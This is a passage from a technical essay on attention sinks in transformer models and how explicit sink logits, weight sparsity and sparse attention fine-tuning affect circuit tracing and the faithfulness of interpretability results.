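| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 | 100% |
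| Skip every feed-forward network | 0.283 | 50% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 18% |
| Zero the key-matrix columns for the three large coordinates | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 | 100% |

Attention spread evenly over the 40 tokens in each text would give the first token about 0.03, so giving that token another position's signal removes the sink entirely. The two swaps show that later layers depend on the feed-forward network's version of the position vector, not the original. Removing the query biases or the three key columns leaves much of the sink in place, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute.

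The shift acts much like a sink logit, since it adds the same amount to one position's score for every query. A model with an explicit sink could replace the path from position vector to feed-forward network to keys with one number per head. The replacement would be approximate, because nearly half the sink remains without the query biases.

This path can mislead someone tracing a different circuit. Suppose a researcher disables the first feed-forward network to find out whether a task needs it. If that weakens the sink, later heads will give more weight to real tokens and their outputs will change. The network could then look essential even if it carried no information about the task.

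Findings about GPT-2's sink also may not apply to other models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks form in models that lack query biases, position vectors, or feed-forward networks. They conclude that sinks form from different components in different architectures, so blocking one component during training may only lead the model to use another.

### Sink logits in weight-sparse models

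Researchers at OpenAI have used explicit sinks in models designed for circuit tracing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. Some of the models also have a sink logit in every attention head. The researchers report that this gives "cleaner attention circuits" with little increase in loss.

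That remark appears in an appendix on the architecture. It doesn't define "cleaner" or give circuit sizes with and without the sink, so it is weak evidence of how much the sink helps.

The paper's main result is about weight sparsity. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average over the training data. Each unit is very small, such as one neuron or one coordinate of a head's query, key or value.

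At the same training loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. This comparison was designed to vary the sparsity of the weights, so it doesn't show that the sink caused the reduction.

One of their simplest circuits, with only 9 edges, comes from a model without sink logits. The circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quote. The first feed-forward network has one neuron that detects an opening quote of either kind and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value, so later tokens attend to the opening quote and copy its type.

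The head doesn't need a sink for this, provided its value is close to zero on tokens that aren't quotes, since in a text without quotes it could spread its attention evenly and still add almost nothing. A readable attention circuit therefore doesn't require an explicit sink.

### A sink that sets a threshold

The circuit for closing lists comes from a model with sink logits, and it uses one of them in the computation. The task is to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues describe three steps:

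1. The embedding of an open bracket writes to three coordinates of the residual stream, which mark the token as a bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 reads these markers as its value. Its query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every token the same weight and outputs the average. The more of the text consists of open brackets, the larger this number is, and it serves as a measure of depth.
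3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query and compares the resulting scores with its sink logit. If the scores are much lower, the head stays off. If they are much higher, it raises the score of the double bracket.

A simplified version shows how the comparison works. Suppose the layer-4 head can attend to $n$ tokens with equal keys, so that all of them have the same score $\ell$, and its sink logit is $s$. The gate that the sink logit creates, which is the share of attention on the text, is then

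$$\sigma(\ell + \ln n - s)$$

With ten tokens and a sink logit of 5, the shares are:

| Score of each token | Attention on the text | Attention on the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 94% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 58% | 42% |
| 4 | 79% | 21% |
| 5 | 91% | 9% |

Without a sink, ordinary softmax would give each of the ten tokens a weight of 0.10 in every row of this table, so the depth signal couldn't change the head's output. The sink logit is a fixed number that the head can compare with the depth, and a researcher can read it directly from the parameters. An ordinary model could use its first token's score for the same comparison, but a researcher would then have to explain how the model sets that score in order to explain the threshold.

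Rescaling each row of the attention map to sum to 1 would hide this algorithm, because the ten tokens would have equal weights for both flat and nested lists. All the information is in how much attention the text receives. This head learned to use the sink in training, unlike the induction head that uses its start token for smoothing, which was designed by hand.

The threshold also depends on text length. In the simplified version, the text gets half the attention when $\ell = s - \ln n$, which is 2.7 for ten tokens and 0.4 for a hundred. The head therefore switches on more easily in longer texts, but the depth signal is also smaller because the layer-2 head averages the same brackets over more tokens.

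Gao and colleagues used the averaging step to predict mistakes. As predicted, the unpruned model closed a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. When a comment before a flat list contained an unmatched open bracket, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models compute depth in a similar way.

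These tests support the averaging step more directly than the threshold. One could test the threshold by changing the layer-4 head's sink logit. If the description is right, raising the logit from 5 to 6 in the simplified version should raise by 1 the score at which the head is half on, and the model should treat some nested lists as flat.

The output also depends on the layer-2 head's own sink logit. If that were also 5, two open brackets would give an output of 2/158 among ten tokens and 2/248 among a hundred, a fall of 36%, compared with 90% for a true average. The head would be closer to counting brackets than averaging them, and long lists would cause less error. The model does behave as though it averages, so the sink in this head is probably weak.

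The three-step account leaves out part of the network. Gao and colleagues removed attention in layer 3 that seemed only to amplify the depth signal, and rescaled what remained to compensate. The coordinates they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components they left out have another 1,217. They say the circuit would probably be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance.

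Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so they can't replace the models people use. To partly address this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its internal vectors and those of an existing dense model. Changing the sparse model's coordinate for quote type and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output a single quote. This is a promising way to study the dense model, though Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

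### Attention rows that can be empty

One can also add sparsity to attention in a model that someone has already trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* keeps softmax but multiplies each attention weight by a random mask that is either 0 or 1:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}A_{ij}v_j, \qquad M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j))$$

An edge from token $j$ to token $i$ exists only if $M_{ij}$ is 1. If every mask value in a row is 0, the row is empty and the head adds nothing at that position. Fine-tuning tries to use as few edges as possible while keeping the prediction loss $L$ at or below a target $\tau$:

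$$\min_\theta \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the sum runs over all heads and layers. In practice, training alternates between adjusting $\theta$ and adjusting a multiplier $\lambda$ in the combined objective

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_\theta\ \Big[\sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) + \lambda(L - \tau)\Big]$$

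When the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and the pressure to remove edges grows. When the loss is too high, $\lambda$ rises and the model can recover.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text length in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges that remain | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both fine-tuned models stayed within 0.01 of their target. Most of GPT-2's rows must be empty, because 0.22% of 64 possible edges is 0.14 edges per row.

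This objective directly discourages attention sinks, because a head that idles by attending to the first token uses one edge per query, while a head with an empty row uses none. Attention to the first token stays high in the later layers of ordinary GPT-2, but in the sparse version it drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 on.

As with Softpick, the remaining weights are hard to compare between texts of different lengths, because the masked tokens still count in the denominator.

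### Smaller circuits after sparse fine-tuning

To compare circuits, the researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its value on an altered prompt. They ranked components by how much the replacement reduced the model's preference for the right answer. They then froze all but the top-ranked components and counted how many they had to leave unfrozen to recover 90% of that preference.

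One task was to copy a string of letters, which induction heads can do. Ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9, most of them with a clear induction pattern. The other GPT-2 tasks were to choose the right person's name and to complete a year with a later one. The OLMo-7B tasks were a version of the name task with longer prompts and a task about a Python function's documentation. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

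It is unknown how much of these reductions comes from removing attention to the sink, because fine-tuning removed edges between real tokens as well as edges to the first token. The sparse GPT-2 was also trained for 1.2 million more steps than the original model it was compared with, so some of the difference could come from the extra training.

The smaller circuits found after fine-tuning don't fully describe the original model. Only 40% to 50% of the most important heads in GPT-2 were the same before and after fine-tuning. The overlap between individual attention edges was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers expected this because they aimed to reorganise the computation. Meister and colleagues also found, in smaller models, that sparser attention doesn't necessarily match the importance of input words.

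### Explaining why a head attended to a token

Circuit tracing in ordinary models often leaves the attention pattern unexplained. Many researchers now use attribution graphs, in which the nodes are features (directions in the model's internal vectors that respond to a recognisable kind of input) and the edges show how strongly one feature affects another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the usual method, which replaces the feed-forward networks with cross-layer transcoders, trained to reproduce each network's output from a small number of features. Like DecompX, the method takes the attention patterns as given.

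In the bracket circuit, a graph built with the layer-4 head's attention held fixed would have no edge for the step that distinguishes flat lists from nested ones. The depth signal affects that head only through its query, so changing the depth has no effect on the head's output when its attention is fixed.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this gap by tracing attention scores back to interactions between features at the query and the key. The idea works because a score is a product of two sums. If the query's vector is a sum of features $f_a$ and the key's vector is a sum of features $g_b$, then, leaving out biases,

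$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_a \sum_b (f_a W_q)\cdot(g_b W_k)$$

Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. Gao and colleagues call this progress, but say it doesn't usually give a simple attention circuit because the influence is spread over many heads.

An ordinary sink adds another complication, because a token's score has to compete with the sink's:

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{i,\text{sink}}} = e^{\,\ell_{ij} - \ell_{i,\text{sink}}}$$

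Suppose a feature at the query raises the score of token A by 2. If it also raises the sink's score by 2, the ratio of A's attention weight to the sink's stays the same, but a researcher who looked only at A's score would think the feature had shifted attention towards A. With a sink logit, the sink's score is constant, so the same feature would multiply the ratio by $e^2$, or about 7.4. An explicit sink therefore makes A's score easier to interpret if the first token is no longer a sink, even when the attention map looks no cleaner. The scores of other real tokens still matter because they also compete for attention.

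Sparse attention reduces the number of heads and tokens one has to consider when tracing a circuit. In ten attribution graphs for GPT-2, explaining 90% of the influence along a graph edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key token pairs in the sparse model. The sparse model keeps only about one attention edge in 450, so most of the attention edges it lost had probably contributed little to the connections in these graphs.

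For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the ordinary model. All five heads read from the word "large" and wrote to the last position. Features for both "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys, which agrees with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of the same kind of prompt.

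The transcoders could make such a computation look simpler than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logical model with a known mechanism, cross-layer transcoders can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of one-step circuits. The resulting explanation predicts the right output but hides the steps in between. The path from "large" to "small" is worth checking for this problem because it consists of five heads in parallel. However, the transcoders for the ordinary GPT-2 could have the same bias, so the bias alone wouldn't explain the difference between the two models.

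### Whether sparse circuits are faithful

The most direct challenge to Gao and colleagues' circuits is Drori's blog post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. But the pruned circuits often worked differently from the full models.

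One test used prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach", after which the model should predict "he". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that "is" had to follow male names and "when" had to follow female ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95% accurate, while the real task needed about 10 units. Pruning can therefore assemble a behaviour that the model doesn't normally have.

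In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit for the real pronoun task had no query or key units, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still predicted the right pronoun because the head's remaining value units responded strongly only to names. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the head didn't need selective attention, although selective attention was an important part of how the full model worked.

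A third test used sentences with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits failed when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it must usually have been matching the first name.

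Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning method and says the results don't count against weight-sparse training. Drori set unused units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 units for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post praised the evidence that units and attention patterns behave differently after pruning, but was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite in their own experiments.

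Another reply suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which units outside the circuit to remove to maximize the loss, rather than removing all of them. A circuit that works only because the removed units' effects happen to cancel out would fail this test.

Gao and colleagues already accept part of this criticism, saying that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant units with values from other inputs instead of one average. But the bracket circuit has better support than Drori's pronoun circuit. It also contains a head with uniform attention, which pruning could have produced, but the full model makes the mistakes on long lists that would be expected from uniform averaging.

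Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than circuits. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when that weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. The rule held reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% of those from Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This is evidence that weight sparsity helps interpretability, but the test covered only feed-forward weights, so it doesn't show whether sinks or sparse attention help.

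### A comparison that would isolate the sink

Measuring what an explicit sink adds would require models that differ only in the sink. One could train dense and weight-sparse models, each with and without sink logits, on the same data and from several random initializations. The same circuit-finding method could then be used to find the smallest circuit in each model at the same task loss. Comparing models of equal sparsity with and without the sink would show the sink's effect, and comparing dense with sparse models would show whether that effect depends on weight sparsity.

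Counting circuit components could still be misleading. Suppose a model without a sink logit uses a circuit of 26 units for a task, but 6 of them only maintain the first-token sink. A model with a sink logit might need 20 units for the same task. Its circuit would be smaller, but the part that solves the task would be no simpler. The comparison should therefore list the units that maintain the sink separately, and count the sink logit as part of any circuit that uses it. It should also check the first token's value vector and attention share, because a model with sink logits can still have an ordinary sink.

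Pruning could also make the model without sink logits look too simple. If it removes the parts that build the sink, the remaining tokens receive more attention and their contributions grow by as much as ten times in the worked example. A few units could then reach the target loss with contributions that never occur in the full model. Drori found a similar problem with layer normalisation, which scaled up the weaker signals in pruned models. Holding the normalisation at its original scale led to much larger circuits. For attention, one could compare the total weight on real tokens before and after pruning, and reject circuits where it changed substantially.

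Sparse fine-tuning needs different controls. An experiment could fine-tune three copies of the same GPT-2 on the same data, for the same number of steps and to the same target loss. The first would keep the original architecture, the second would add sink logits with no penalty on edges, and the third would use the mask and the penalty. If the copy with sink logits also needed far fewer than 61 heads for the letter-copying task, and the copy with the original architecture did not, much of the reduction would come from giving heads a way to do nothing.
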